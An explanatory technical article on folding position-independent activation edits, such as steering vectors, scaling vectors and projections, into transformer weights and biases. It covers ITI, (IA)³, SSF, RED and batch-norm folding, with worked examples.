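# Folding position-independent activation edits into weights and biases

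## What does it mean to fold an activation edit into a model's weights?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and they differ from text to text. Training sets the model's parameters, which then stay the same for every text. Most parameters are in weight matrices, which multiply a vector. Some models also have biases, constant vectors that a layer adds to its result.

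An activation edit changes a model's activation vectors while the model runs. Researchers use these edits to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. A common edit adds a steering vector, a fixed vector that represents a concept or way of answering. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes the most widely used method for finding one, which takes the average activation over a set of prompts that show the concept and subtracts the average over a contrasting set. Other edits multiply each coordinate of an activation by the matching entry of a fixed scaling vector, or remove the activation's component along a chosen direction (a projection edit). All of these edits normally run as a hook, which is code that intercepts an activation and changes it before the computation continues.

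Folding an edit means removing the hook that applies it and permanently changing the model's weights or biases so that its ordinary computation produces the edited activations. Whether this works depends on what the edit does and where in the model it happens.

### One transformer block

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks that each contain an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The design below is the one in *LLaMA* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta, and *GatedV* (2026) still takes it as the baseline for its experiments. Let x be the vector that one token carries into the block, and let ⊙ multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The block computes

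u = N(x)

y = x + W_O m

p = N(y)

x⁺ = y + W_D (σ(W_G p) ⊙ (W_U p))

and hands x⁺ to the next block. Apart from the names, these are the equations that Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, set out for four models of the LLaMA and Qwen families.

N is a normalization. These models use RMSNorm, which computes N(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε). Here mean(x²) is the average of the squared coordinates of x, ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶ in *GatedV*), and g is the gain, a vector learned in training. The design is called pre-norm because N acts on the input of each layer.

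Attention produces the vector m. An attention layer has several heads, and each head multiplies u by its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The W_Q and W_K products determine how much weight the current token gives to itself and to each earlier token. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' W_V products, and the layer concatenates the heads' averages to form m. Only attention lets one token's vector influence another's, because every other step in the block applies the same function, with the same parameters, to each token separately.

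In the last equation, σ is SiLU, a smooth activation function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The MLP is called gated because one branch, σ(W_G p), multiplies the other.

The terms x and y that stand alone on the right are the skip connections. They make the vector that travels up the stack a running sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes layers as reading from it and writing to it. The write matrices are the embedding matrix, which supplies the first x, and the W_O and W_D of every block. The read matrices are W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_G and W_U, along with the unembedding matrix, which turns the final normalized stream into scores for the next token. Every read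 matrix receives N(x) or N(y), never the stream itself. In the *GatedV* baseline, the embedding and the unembedding share their weights, so a fold into either one would alter both.

The equations contain no biases because this family of models has none. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes that GPT-2 has bias vectors in all its layers, while LLaMA has none. If a formula below includes a bias b that the model lacks, b is zero.

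### Edits, sites and folds

An activation edit replaces an activation h with e(h) at some point in this computation, called its site. The site might be the output of W_D before it joins the stream, the stream just afterwards, or the normalized vector p. The same edit can be easy to fold at one of these sites and impossible at another.

The edit is position-independent if it applies the same function e, with the same parameters, at every token. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* describes the usual practice as adding one steering vector at all input tokens, which meets this condition. The edit in the *Steering Awareness* (2025) experiments doesn't meet it, because the hook adds a concept vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

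A fold is exact if the folded model and the model with the hook give equal outputs for every input in exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic excludes rounding differences, which can arise when a computer does the same sum in a different order. A replacement that matches the hook on a thousand test prompts but not on every input is an approximation.

An edit can be folded into either the layer that produces the edited activation (a backward fold) or the layer that takes it as input (a forward fold).

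### The two basic identities

Suppose a linear layer produces h = Wz + b from an input z, and the edit multiplies h by a scaling vector s and then adds a steering vector v. Write diag(s) for the matrix with the coordinates of s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it from the left multiplies each row of W by the matching coordinate of s, and so

s ⊙ h + v = (diag(s) W) z + (s ⊙ b + v).

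The right-hand side is again a matrix times z plus a constant vector, so it is an ordinary linear layer with new weights diag(s)W and new bias s ⊙ b + v. If every coordinate of s is one, only the bias changes. If v is zero, s scales both the weights and the old bias.

By the same reasoning, any matrix A can replace diag(s): Ah + v = (AW)z + (Ab + v). A projection edit that removes the direction of a unit vector d has A = I − ddᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) embed projection edits this way, replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW.

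On the added vector, two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat a steering vector as equivalent to an adjustment of the bias. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights. Both are right if "weights" means matrices only. When z is zero, W′z is zero too, whatever W′ may be, so no matrix can supply a constant v for every z. A bias can. (Even the restriction to matrices has a way round it, which Elhage and colleagues mention in passing: give z an extra coordinate that always equals one, and the bias becomes one more column of the matrix.)

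For the forward direction, let R be a matrix that reads h directly. Then

R(h + v) = Rh + Rv.

Since R and v are fixed, Rv is a constant vector, so it can be added to the reading layer as a bias. A scaling vector s can also be folded forward, because R(s ⊙ h) = (R diag(s))h. This scales the columns of R, whereas the backward fold scaled the rows of W. If several matrices take h as input, each needs its own fold, or some of them will receive the unedited vector.

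Interpretability researchers already routinely make this kind of forward fold. In LLaMA 2, the gain g is the last step of each normalization, so the input to the downstream matrices is g ⊙ n, where n is the vector before the gain. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) absorbs g into those matrices in every case, and notes that the result is mathematically equivalent and easier to analyse. In the block above, this means replacing W_Q, W_K and W_V with W_Q diag(g), W_K diag(g) and W_V diag(g), and doing the same for W_G and W_U with the gain of the second normalization.

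### A worked example

For a two-dimensional example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let b be zero, and let z = (3, 1). Then h = Wz + b = (1·3 + 2·1, 0·3 + 1·1) = (5, 1).

If the edit adds v = (0.5, −1) to h = (5, 1), a hook would change h to (5.5, 0). The backward fold leaves W unchanged and sets the bias to (0.5, −1), so the layer computes (5, 1) + (0.5, −1) = (5.5, 0).

A second edit scales the result by s = (2, 0.5). A hook would do this by turning (5.5, 0) into (11, 0). We can fold this edit too by multiplying the rows of W by 2 and 0.5, which gives (2, 4) and (0, 0.5), and multiplying the entries of the bias from the first fold by the same factors, which gives (1, −0.5). For z = (3, 1), the new matrix gives (2·3 + 4·1, 0.5·1) = (10, 0.5), and adding the bias gives (11, 0), the same result as with the hook.

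One input is weak evidence, so we also check z = (1, 0). The original layer gives h = (1, 0), which the first hook changes to (1.5, −1) and the second to (3, −0.5). The folded layer gives the same result, (2, 0) + (1, −0.5) = (3, −0.5).

The order of the scaling and the addition affects the folded bias. If the hooks scale first and then add v, they turn (5, 1) into (10, 0.5) and then into (10.5, −0.5). The folded weights are the same as before, but the bias is now v itself, (0.5, −1), because v is added after the scaling.

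For the forward fold, suppose R has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). With the hook, R maps (5.5, 0) to (5.5, 5.5). Without the hook, it maps (5, 1) to (5, 6). Adding the new bias, Rv = (0.5, 0.5 − 1) = (0.5, −0.5), to (5, 6) gives (5.5, 5.5), the same output as with the hook.

### Why the edit must be affine and the same at every token

A linear layer with a bias can compute only affine functions, those of the form "matrix times input plus constant", so an edit can be folded into the layer only if the edited output is still an affine function of the input. An edit that sets negative coordinates to zero does not meet this condition in the toy layer. An affine function maps the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. At z = (3, 1), the edit leaves h = (5, 1) unchanged, and at z = (−3, −1), it changes h from (−5, −1) to (0, 0). An affine function with these two outputs would give (2.5,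 0.5) at the midpoint, z = (0, 0). The edited output there is (0, 0), so no choice of weights and bias can reproduce this edit.

The second condition is necessary because a transformer layer applies the same W and b to every token. Suppose z = (3, 1) is the input at two tokens and a hook adds v only at the second. To reproduce this without the hook, the layer would have to return (5, 1) for one token and (5.5, 0) for the other from identical inputs, which no function can do.

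People accept these limits because folding produces an ordinary checkpoint, a parameter file that standard software can load and run. Nobody has to ship or maintain a hook, and the edit adds little or no overhead at run time. Glass and colleagues also note that embedded steering gives developers a way to build a behaviour into a model before release. For steering vectors in LLaMA-style models, however, the software must accept a bias in a layer that originally had none.

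### The origin in batch normalization

Engineers folded scales and shifts into weights before anyone steered a language model. The practice comes from image networks, whose main layers are convolutions, linear operations that apply one small set of weights at every location of a picture. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, inserted a further step after such layers. During training it takes each channel (the counterpart of a coordinate), subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy freeze the mean μ and the variance at fixed values. What remains is one scale and one shift per channel:

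s = γ / √(variance + ε), v = β − sμ.

For example, if γ = 2, β = 1, μ = 4 and the square root equals 4, then s is 0.5 and v is −1. The original formula turns an activation of 10 into 2·(10 − 4)/4 + 1 = 4, and the shorter one gives the same result, 0.5·10 − 1 = 4. Ioffe and Szegedy also treat all locations in a channel the same way, which is the image network's version of position independence.

In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) describe batch normalization as a separate block during training. For use on a phone, they fold its scale and shift into the weights and biases of the layer before it. These networks store weights as 8-bit integers, so Jacob and colleagues round the weights after scaling them, as the finished network will. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives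 the result in a form that matches the backward identity term for term: a scale c and a shift d turn each weight w into cw and each bias b into cb + d. *An Overview of Arithmetic Adaptations for Inference of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) states the same rule for a whole convolution.

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) note in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that batch normalization can be folded into the previous or next linear layer. They add that, besides saving arithmetic, this means the hardware no longer has to move and round an intermediate result. *Accelerating HEVC Intra Partitioning via a CNN-Hierarchical Attention Transformer Hybrid* (2026) fuses batch normalization into both the convolutions and the classifier's linear layers in a network that speeds up video compression.

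The scale need not come from a normalization. In *ESCA*, Zhu, Shang and Zhang (2025) choose a positive scale for each channel of a network that renders faces for virtual reality, to reduce extreme activations before rounding. They fold the scale into the weights and bias of the preceding layer and its inverse into the weights of the following layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

Even batch normalization cannot always be folded. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (2022) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for folding a batch-normalization layer in any architecture. Folding is harder in transformers because LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new scale from each token's vector. Elhage and colleagues say that batch normalization folds fully into the adjacent parameters, while layer normalization merges with them only up to a variable scaling.

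## When is an added vector the same as a change of bias?

Most steering hooks add a vector v to the residual stream. No single layer produces this stream, but a backward fold is still possible in a pre-norm block because the stream is a sum, and adding v to a sum gives the same result as adding v to any one of its terms.

### The middle and the end of a block

Suppose a hook adds v to the stream at the end of a block. Write a for the vector that enters W_D, so that a = σ(W_G p) ⊙ (W_U p). The hook produces

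x⁺ + v = (y + W_D a) + v = y + (W_D a + v).

The last bracket is W_D with a bias of v, so the fold is exact. The same fold works for a hook that adds v at the input of the next block, since that is the same point in the stream.

If the hook adds v between attention and the MLP instead, the same step gives

y + v = x + (W_O m + v),

and v becomes a bias on W_O. Both folds require that nothing sits between the write matrix and the stream. Some models normalize a layer's output before adding it, and there a bias of v on the write matrix does not arrive in the stream as v.

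The two biases are not interchangeable. A vector added to the bias on W_O changes y, which is the input to the block's MLP, but a vector added to the bias on W_D enters only after the MLP has run. A block with a single coordinate shows the difference, with every weight and gain set to 1, ε ignored, y = −1 and v = 2.

- With v on W_O, the stream becomes 1 before the MLP. Normalization leaves it at 1, the MLP returns SiLU(1)·1 ≈ 0.73, and the block outputs 1 + 0.73 = 1.73.
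- With v on W_D, the MLP receives −1 and returns SiLU(−1)·(−1) ≈ 0.27. The block outputs −1 + 0.27 + 2 = 1.27.

In general the outputs differ by MLP(y + v) − MLP(y), where MLP includes the normalization. This difference depends on y, so no constant can make up for it. Anyone who folds a steering vector therefore has to know exactly where its hook was.

For the same reason, vectors added at several layers need several biases. Suppose a hook adds v₁ after block 10 and v₂ after block 11. Then v₁ belongs in a bias on the W_D of block 10, and v₂ in a bias on the W_D of block 11. Putting v₁ + v₂ in the block 11 bias would account for the v₁ that the skip connection carries unchanged through block 11, but the attention and MLP of that block would compute their outputs from a stream without v₁. Two vectors can share a bias only if they enter at the same site. A vector that the hook adds once needs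 only one bias, because the skip connections carry it to all later blocks. Repeating the bias in each later block would add the vector again there.

Adding a constant vector inside a layer is also equivalent to adding biases. A constant t added to the input a of W_D is equivalent to a bias of W_D t on that matrix. A constant v added to the normalized vector p is equivalent to two biases, W_G v on W_G and W_U v on W_U. In the second case, only this MLP receives v, because the skip connection carries y, not p.

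### Shifting chosen attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited the outputs of attention heads to make LLaMA models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each selected head h, they computed the direction θ_h from the average activation on false answers to the average on true answers, and the standard deviation σ_h of the head's activations along that direction. During generation, the hook adds ασ_hθ_h to the head's output, where α is a strength that the user chooses.

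To fold this, recall that m is the concatenation of the heads' outputs m_h. Cut the columns of W_O into matching groups, one matrix W_Oʰ per head, so that W_O m is the sum of all the products W_Oʰ m_h. With the hook, the attention layer writes

Σ_h W_Oʰ (m_h + ασ_hθ_h) = W_O m + α Σ_h σ_h W_Oʰ θ_h,

where θ_h is zero for the heads that Li and colleagues did not select. The last term contains no activations, so it is one constant vector, and it can serve as the bias of W_O. This is the formula that Li and colleagues give in their section 5.2. They set the bias equal to this term, which is right for LLaMA. A model that already had a bias on W_O would need the term added to it.

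For example, take two heads with one output coordinate each, and let W_O have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). If the hook edits only head 2, with α = 15, σ = 0.1 and θ = 1, it changes m by (0, 1.5). The folded bias is W_O times this vector, which is (3, 1.5).

However many heads the hook edits, the result is the same as adding a single vector at each layer. Li and colleagues describe ITI as less intrusive than earlier methods that edit the stream after the MLP, because it leaves irrelevant heads alone. Algebraically, the difference is in how they choose the vector, which must be a combination of the columns of W_O that belong to the selected heads. Once they have chosen it, ITI is ordinary steering applied between attention and the MLP.

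ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5%, using directions found from 5% of the questions. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% when Li and colleagues found directions on each half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The edit also made LLaMA-7B somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its cross-entropy loss from 2.16 to 2.48.

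Several edited models are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model files. The model card for *honest_llama_7B* lists the top 48 heads and a strength of 15, the settings Li and colleagues chose in their paper. In the card for *honest llama2 chat 7B*, Li reports building the intervention into a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and says he lacked a large enough GPU to do the same for the bigger models.

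There is also a version that keeps the edit as a hook, *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* on Hugging Face, and its file sizes fit the formula. The file for one layer, which the hook applies at the output of W_O, takes up 10.1 kB. One vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each needs 8.2 kB, so the file has room for a single vector and little else. (A hook can also skip some tokens, such as those of the prompt, which a bias cannot.)

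### A vector added before the first block

Before the first block, the embedding matrix has written to the stream, but no W_O or W_D has. The matrix stores one row per vocabulary entry, and each token enters the model as its row. If we add v to every row, including the rows for special tokens, every token enters with v added.

This fold needs no bias parameter. The embedding matrix's input is a vector with a one at the token's own entry and zeros elsewhere. Its coordinates always sum to one, so this sum can replace a bias just as an extra constant coordinate can. Google's Gemma models multiply the embedding by the square root of the stream's width before the first block, so there we have to add v divided by that root.

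Many models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, and in those the fold changes the scores too. Let f be the final normalized vector and E_t the row for vocabulary entry t. The score of t, called its logit, was E_t · f, and after the fold it is

(E_t + v) · f = E_t · f + v · f.

The extra term v · f varies from one position in the text to the next, but at any one position it is the same for every t. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding c to every logit multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, and this factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. Dividing the logits by a temperature before sampling doesn't affect this result.

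A fold that shifts every logit by the same amount is no longer exact if the model caps its logits. Gemma 2, which shares its embedding and unembedding weights, replaces each logit ℓ with 30·tanh(ℓ/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Suppose two entries have logits of 10 and 0. Capping turns these into 9.65 and 0, so the odds between them are about 15,000 to 1. If the fold first shifts both logits by 20, the capped values are 22.85 and 17.48, and the odds fall to about 210 to 1.

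One remedy is to store the old matrix separately for the unembedding, but this requires memory for a second matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, we can avoid this because the model adds a learned vector for each position in the text to the token's embedding. We can add v to all of those position vectors and leave the shared matrix unchanged.

### Models that have no biases

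Everywhere else, the fold needs a bias on W_O or W_D, which many models lack, including those in the two papers that seemed to disagree about whether weights can absorb an added vector. Xu and colleagues write a bias into every linear layer, but the models they test, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, have none on W_O or W_D. The Llama, Qwen and SOLAR checkpoints that Glass and colleagues edit have none there either.

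Using only matrices limits what an edit can do. To make answers shorter, Glass and colleagues amplify an activation's existing component along a brevity direction. As they point out, this cannot induce an absent feature, because multiplying a component of zero leaves zero. Adding a vector can induce a feature even when its component is zero.

Someone who folds a steering vector into a LLaMA-style model therefore has to create the bias first. One way is to ship code with the model. The Hugging Face repository for *honest_llama2_chat_7B* includes its own definitions of the LLaMA architecture and configuration, and the loading instructions on the model card use an option that permits such code to run. Users must then trust a stranger's code as well as the model's parameters, and the model works only in software that can run that code.

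The other way is to use a configuration setting. In the transformers library, the LLaMA configuration has a switch called attention_bias, which adds biases to all of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and one called mlp_bias, which adds them to all of W_G, W_U and W_D. The fold fills in the required bias and sets the others to zero. A later upload of *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, from a different account, lists no custom code, which suggests that it uses this method.

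Every other program that loads the file must support the bias. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, added support for attention biases in the code change *llama : support attention bias on LLaMA architecture*, in order to run InternLM and converted Qwen models. It now checks whether a LLaMA-type file contains biases for the four attention matrices. An ITI fold needs one of these biases, but a vector folded into W_D needs a bias that this change does not provide. A loader that does not expect a bias may skip it with only a warning and run the model unsteered, so it is worth comparing the outputs of the hooked and folded models after loading.

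### Do a steering vector and a bias train differently?

So far v has been a finished vector, but researchers also train steering vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the model's error. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, present a lemma that a steering vector and a bias in the same layer receive different gradients. If so, the two could have different values after training, even though either could reproduce the other's effect.

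Their comparison starts from g, the gradient of the error with respect to the stream at the end of the layer. If a hook adds αw to the stream, with α fixed and w trainable, the gradient for w is αg. For the bias, they describe a layer that takes in a stream vector h₀ and computes

r = W h₀ + b

h = h₀ + f(r),

where f stands for whatever happens between the bias and the stream. They give the gradient for b as Wᵀ Jᵀ g, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Since this generally points in a different direction from g, they conclude that the two kinds of training explore different sets of parameters.

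The factor Wᵀ in the lemma's formula is a mistake. The derivative of r with respect to b is the identity, as Wu and colleagues state one line earlier, so the chain rule gives Jᵀ g. Wᵀ belongs in the gradient for h₀, because h₀ is multiplied by W. To check this in one dimension, let W = 3 and h₀ = 2, let f leave its input unchanged, and let the error be h itself. Then h = 2 + 6 + b, and its derivative with respect to b is 1, but the lemma's formula gives 3.

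With the correction, the answer depends on f. If nothing follows the bias except the addition to the stream, J is the identity and the gradient for b is g, the same as the gradient of a steering vector with α = 1. A run that trains the bias and a run that trains the vector would then stay identical in exact arithmetic, provided they start from the same values and use the same optimizer. Another fixed value of α changes only the step size. In plain gradient descent with step size η, each update changes αw by −α²ηg, so a bias trained with step size α²η follows the same path.

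This is the case in a LLaMA-style block for a bias on W_O or W_D, the two examples that Wu and colleagues mention. The order of the terms in a sum affects neither the result nor the gradient, so their informal explanation, that the bias enters before the skip connection and the steering vector after it, does not distinguish the two. The bias and the steering vector should be compared at the same site. A bias on W_O receives a different gradient from a steering vector at the end of the block, because the bias's gradient also includes a path through the MLP, but it is equivalent to a steering vector between attention and the MLP.

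The lemma's conclusion does hold for the models in the paper's experiments. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize each layer's output before adding it to the stream, so f is a normalization, J is not the identity, and the two gradients generally point in different directions. In those models, adding a bias to the write matrix is already a different edit from adding a vector to the stream.

### One trained vector per layer

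In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn about mathematics from trained steering vectors alone. They froze all the weights of seven models and trained one vector per block by reinforcement learning, rewarding each solution that put the correct answer in a prescribed box. Their code adds the vector to the block's output at every token, but elsewhere they describe the method as training additive biases in the MLPs. Both descriptions are accurate for the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they used, because a vector added at the end of a block is a bias on W_D.

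A model with L blocks and a stream of width d needs L × d trained numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B this is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072, about 0.0016% of the model's parameters. Sinii and colleagues compared the result with reinforcement learning on all the weights, using six benchmarks that range from school competitions to olympiad problems. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Before training | One vector per block | All weights trained |
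|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

For six of the seven models, the vectors match, exceed or come within a percentage point of full training. For the seventh, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they recover about 70% of the gain. Where starting scores were lowest, the gains probably exaggerate how much mathematics the models learned. Part of a rise from 0.3% to 23%, for example, may come from learning to put the answer in the box, although full training would benefit from this just as much. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Sinii and colleagues call for broader tests.

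Training so few numbers also saves time, because after every step the training program has to copy the updated parameters to the program that generates solutions. For Qwen2.5-14B, this copying took 52 minutes over 314 steps when training all the weights and 34 seconds when training only the vectors.

In a further experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested them on problems from the same set. The vectors fell short of full training by 5.1, 6.6 and 6.1 points on three models and equalled it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspected that the gaps arise because every token receives the same vector, so they also trained a low-rank update, a small matrix BA added to W_D. This update adds BAa to the stream, where a is the token's own activation, so the addition varies from token to token. The update also folds exactly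 into the weights as W_D + BA.

On the three models with gaps, the low-rank update reduced them to 2.4, 1.1 and 2.3 points but did not close them, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always bridges the remaining gap. When they trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a harder set of problems, the update fell 3.1 points short of full training, compared with 5.3 for the vectors.

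## When is a scaling vector the same as a rescaling of weights?

To fold a steering vector into a LLaMA-style model, we usually have to create a bias first. A scaling vector needs no new parameters, because multiplying an activation by fixed factors has the same effect as multiplying the entries of an adjacent weight matrix. The fold is exact whenever a matrix comes directly before or after the site, as it does at most sites inside an attention layer or an MLP. (Scaling the whole residual stream is harder, because the skip connection carries the stream past every matrix.)

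### Rows for outputs, columns for inputs

We have already seen that scaling a layer's output multiplies the rows of its matrix W and also its bias b. Scaling its input multiplies the columns of W but leaves the bias alone, since the layer adds b only after multiplying its input by W:

W(s ⊙ z) + b = (W diag(s)) z + b.

Let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let b = (1, 1), z = (3, 1) and s = (2, 0.5). The unedited layer returns (6, 2).

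- A hook on the output returns (12, 1). The row rule gives a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (0, 0.5) and a bias of (2, 0.5). The folded layer returns (10, 0.5) + (2, 0.5) = (12, 1).
- A hook on the input changes z to (6, 0.5), so the layer returns (7, 0.5) + (1, 1) = (8, 1.5). The column rule gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0.5) and keeps the bias, which also leads to (8, 1.5).

Multiplying the columns instead of the rows therefore gives (8, 1.5), not the correctly scaled output (12, 1). Multiplying the correct rows but not the bias gives (11, 1.5).

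If a matrix isn't square, mixing up its rows and columns usually causes an error because s has the wrong length. But W_O in LLaMA-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, so the code runs whether s scales the rows or the columns, and only one is right. In PyTorch, a standard linear layer stores one row per output, and the obvious expression s * W multiplies the columns. GPT-2's layers store their matrices the other way round. MindNLP, a library that implements its own version of the scaling method described next, has a fan_in_fan_out setting for this layout.

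### Scaling keys, values and hidden units

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, introduced (IA)³, which adapts a model to a task by training only scaling vectors. They applied it to T0, a language model with an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. In preliminary experiments, they found it was enough to scale the keys (the W_K products), the values (the W_V products) and the MLP's hidden units (the vector that enters W_D), rather than every activation. The three vectors l_k, l_v and l_ff start with every coordinate equal to one, so the model initially behaves as before.

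Each vector has an exact fold:

| Vector | Site | New weights | New bias | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_k | output of W_K | diag(l_k) W_K | l_k ⊙ b_K | diag(l_k − 1) W_K |
| l_v | output of W_V | diag(l_v) W_V | l_v ⊙ b_V | diag(l_v − 1) W_V |
| l_ff | input of W_D | W_D diag(l_ff) | b_D, unchanged | W_D diag(l_ff − 1) |

An encoder block needs these three folds. A decoder block needs five because its second attention layer, which reads from the encoder, has its own key and value scaling vectors.

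Liu and colleagues justify merging with the identity l ⊙ Wx = (l ⊙ W)x. This is the row rule without a bias, and T0's linear layers have no biases. The identity does not cover l_ff, which multiplies the hidden units after the activation function and so cannot simply be merged into the rows of the preceding matrix. But they also point out that each of their multiplications occurs next to a matrix multiplication, and for l_ff the adjacent matrix is W_D.

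The column rule also removes the overhead of l_ff, because the hidden units are multiplied by l_ff and then immediately by the next matrix. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of fine-tuning methods, describes l_k and l_v as mergeable and l_ff as the only source of overhead, even though its own pseudocode shows these two multiplications in a row.

The same folds work in a LLaMA-style block. The column rule applies because the hidden vector a enters W_D directly. For the keys, the hook must act on the output of W_K before the model applies rotary position encoding.

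### How a library does the merge

Hugging Face implements (IA)³ in PEFT, its library for fine-tuning models with few trainable parameters. According to the documentation, the vectors scale the outputs of the key and value layers and the input of the second feedforward layer, W_D, and the method adds no latency because users can merge the vectors into the base model.

Two lists in the configuration determine which rule applies. In Hugging Face's example for version 0.19.0, one list names all the layers that receive a vector, and the other names those that receive it on their input. A layer named only in the first list receives its vector on its output.

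As of late 2024, PEFT's code stores a vector that scales a layer's outputs as a column and one that scales its inputs as a row. Multiplying the weight matrix element-wise by the column scales its rows, and multiplying it by the row scales its columns. The merge function also multiplies the bias, unless the configuration lists the layer as feedforward. This agrees with the row and column rules.

AI2 Tango, another library that offers (IA)³, applies the scaling vector after multiplying the input by the weights and adding the bias. GPT-2 has biases throughout, so a merge that changed only the weights would leave an error of (s − 1) ⊙ b at every token. GPT-2 also stores W_Q, W_K and W_V side by side as one matrix, so a merge of l_k and l_v must leave the query part of both the matrix and the bias unchanged.

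### Scaling and shifting together

*Scaling & Shifting Your Features* (Lian, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar method, SSF, for image models. SSF freezes the model and adds a trainable scale γ and shift β after its operations, including attention, MLP and normalization layers. For a linear layer with weights w and bias b, the scale and shift fold backward as they did for batch normalization, so the merged weight is diag(γ)w and the merged bias is γ ⊙ b + β. For an image transformer with about 86 million parameters, SSF trains about 0.28 million parameters, and the merged model is no larger than the original.

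When the operation is a LayerNorm, there is no weight matrix in front of the scale and shift. But LayerNorm ends by multiplying its normalized vector n by a gain g and adding a bias b, so we can merge them there:

γ ⊙ (g ⊙ n + b) + β = (γ ⊙ g) ⊙ n + (γ ⊙ b + β).

RMSNorm has a gain but no bias. So in a LLaMA-style model, γ can be multiplied into the gain, but β has to become a bias added after each matrix that multiplies the normalized vector.

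Lian and colleagues considered computing γ and β from each image, as some earlier methods do, but decided against it, partly because the extra network might need a nonlinear activation function, which would make merging intractable. Even a linear network would prevent the merge. If γ is proportional to x, for example, then γ ⊙ x contains the squares of the coordinates of x, and no linear layer can produce those for every input.

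Fixed scales and shifts also make it possible to combine several edits. Mancusi, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Is Multiple Object Tracking a Matter of Specialization?*, built a system that follows pedestrians through video. It has separately trained modules for different kinds of scene, such as indoor and outdoor ones. In the convolutional part of the network, each module i is a pair γ_i, β_i that acts on a layer's output F. Mancusi and colleagues average the modules that suit a scene, using weights λ_i that add up to one:

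Σ_i λ_i (γ_i ⊙ F + β_i) = (Σ_i λ_i γ_i) ⊙ F + Σ_i λ_i β_i.

The average of the edits is again one scale and one shift, which can be folded into the previous layer. Averaging the edits is different from applying them in succession. Scales of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25, but their product is 1. The identity also holds only for one layer at a time. Later layers are nonlinear, so the combined network's output is generally not the average of the separate networks' outputs.

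### Does representation editing merge?

In *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the method has the same form as SSF but acts at fewer sites. Representation editing (RED) trains one scaling vector s and one added vector v for each block and computes

h₂ = s ⊙ h₁ + v.

Wu, Liu and colleagues present RED as an alternative to changing a model's weights, but whether it is equivalent to a weight change depends on what h₁ is. They describe h₁ as the representation that the feed-forward sub-layer (MLP) generates. If we take this literally, h₁ = W_D a + b, and RED merges exactly into the weights and bias, which become diag(s)W_D and s ⊙ b + v.

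*ReFT* (2024), which proposes a different family of activation edits, describes RED more loosely, as an edit to the hidden representation in every layer. It also notes that editing every token increases the cost of running the model. If "hidden representation" means the residual stream after the MLP's output has joined it, the edited stream is

s ⊙ (y + W_D a + b) + v = s ⊙ y + (diag(s) W_D) a + s ⊙ b + v.

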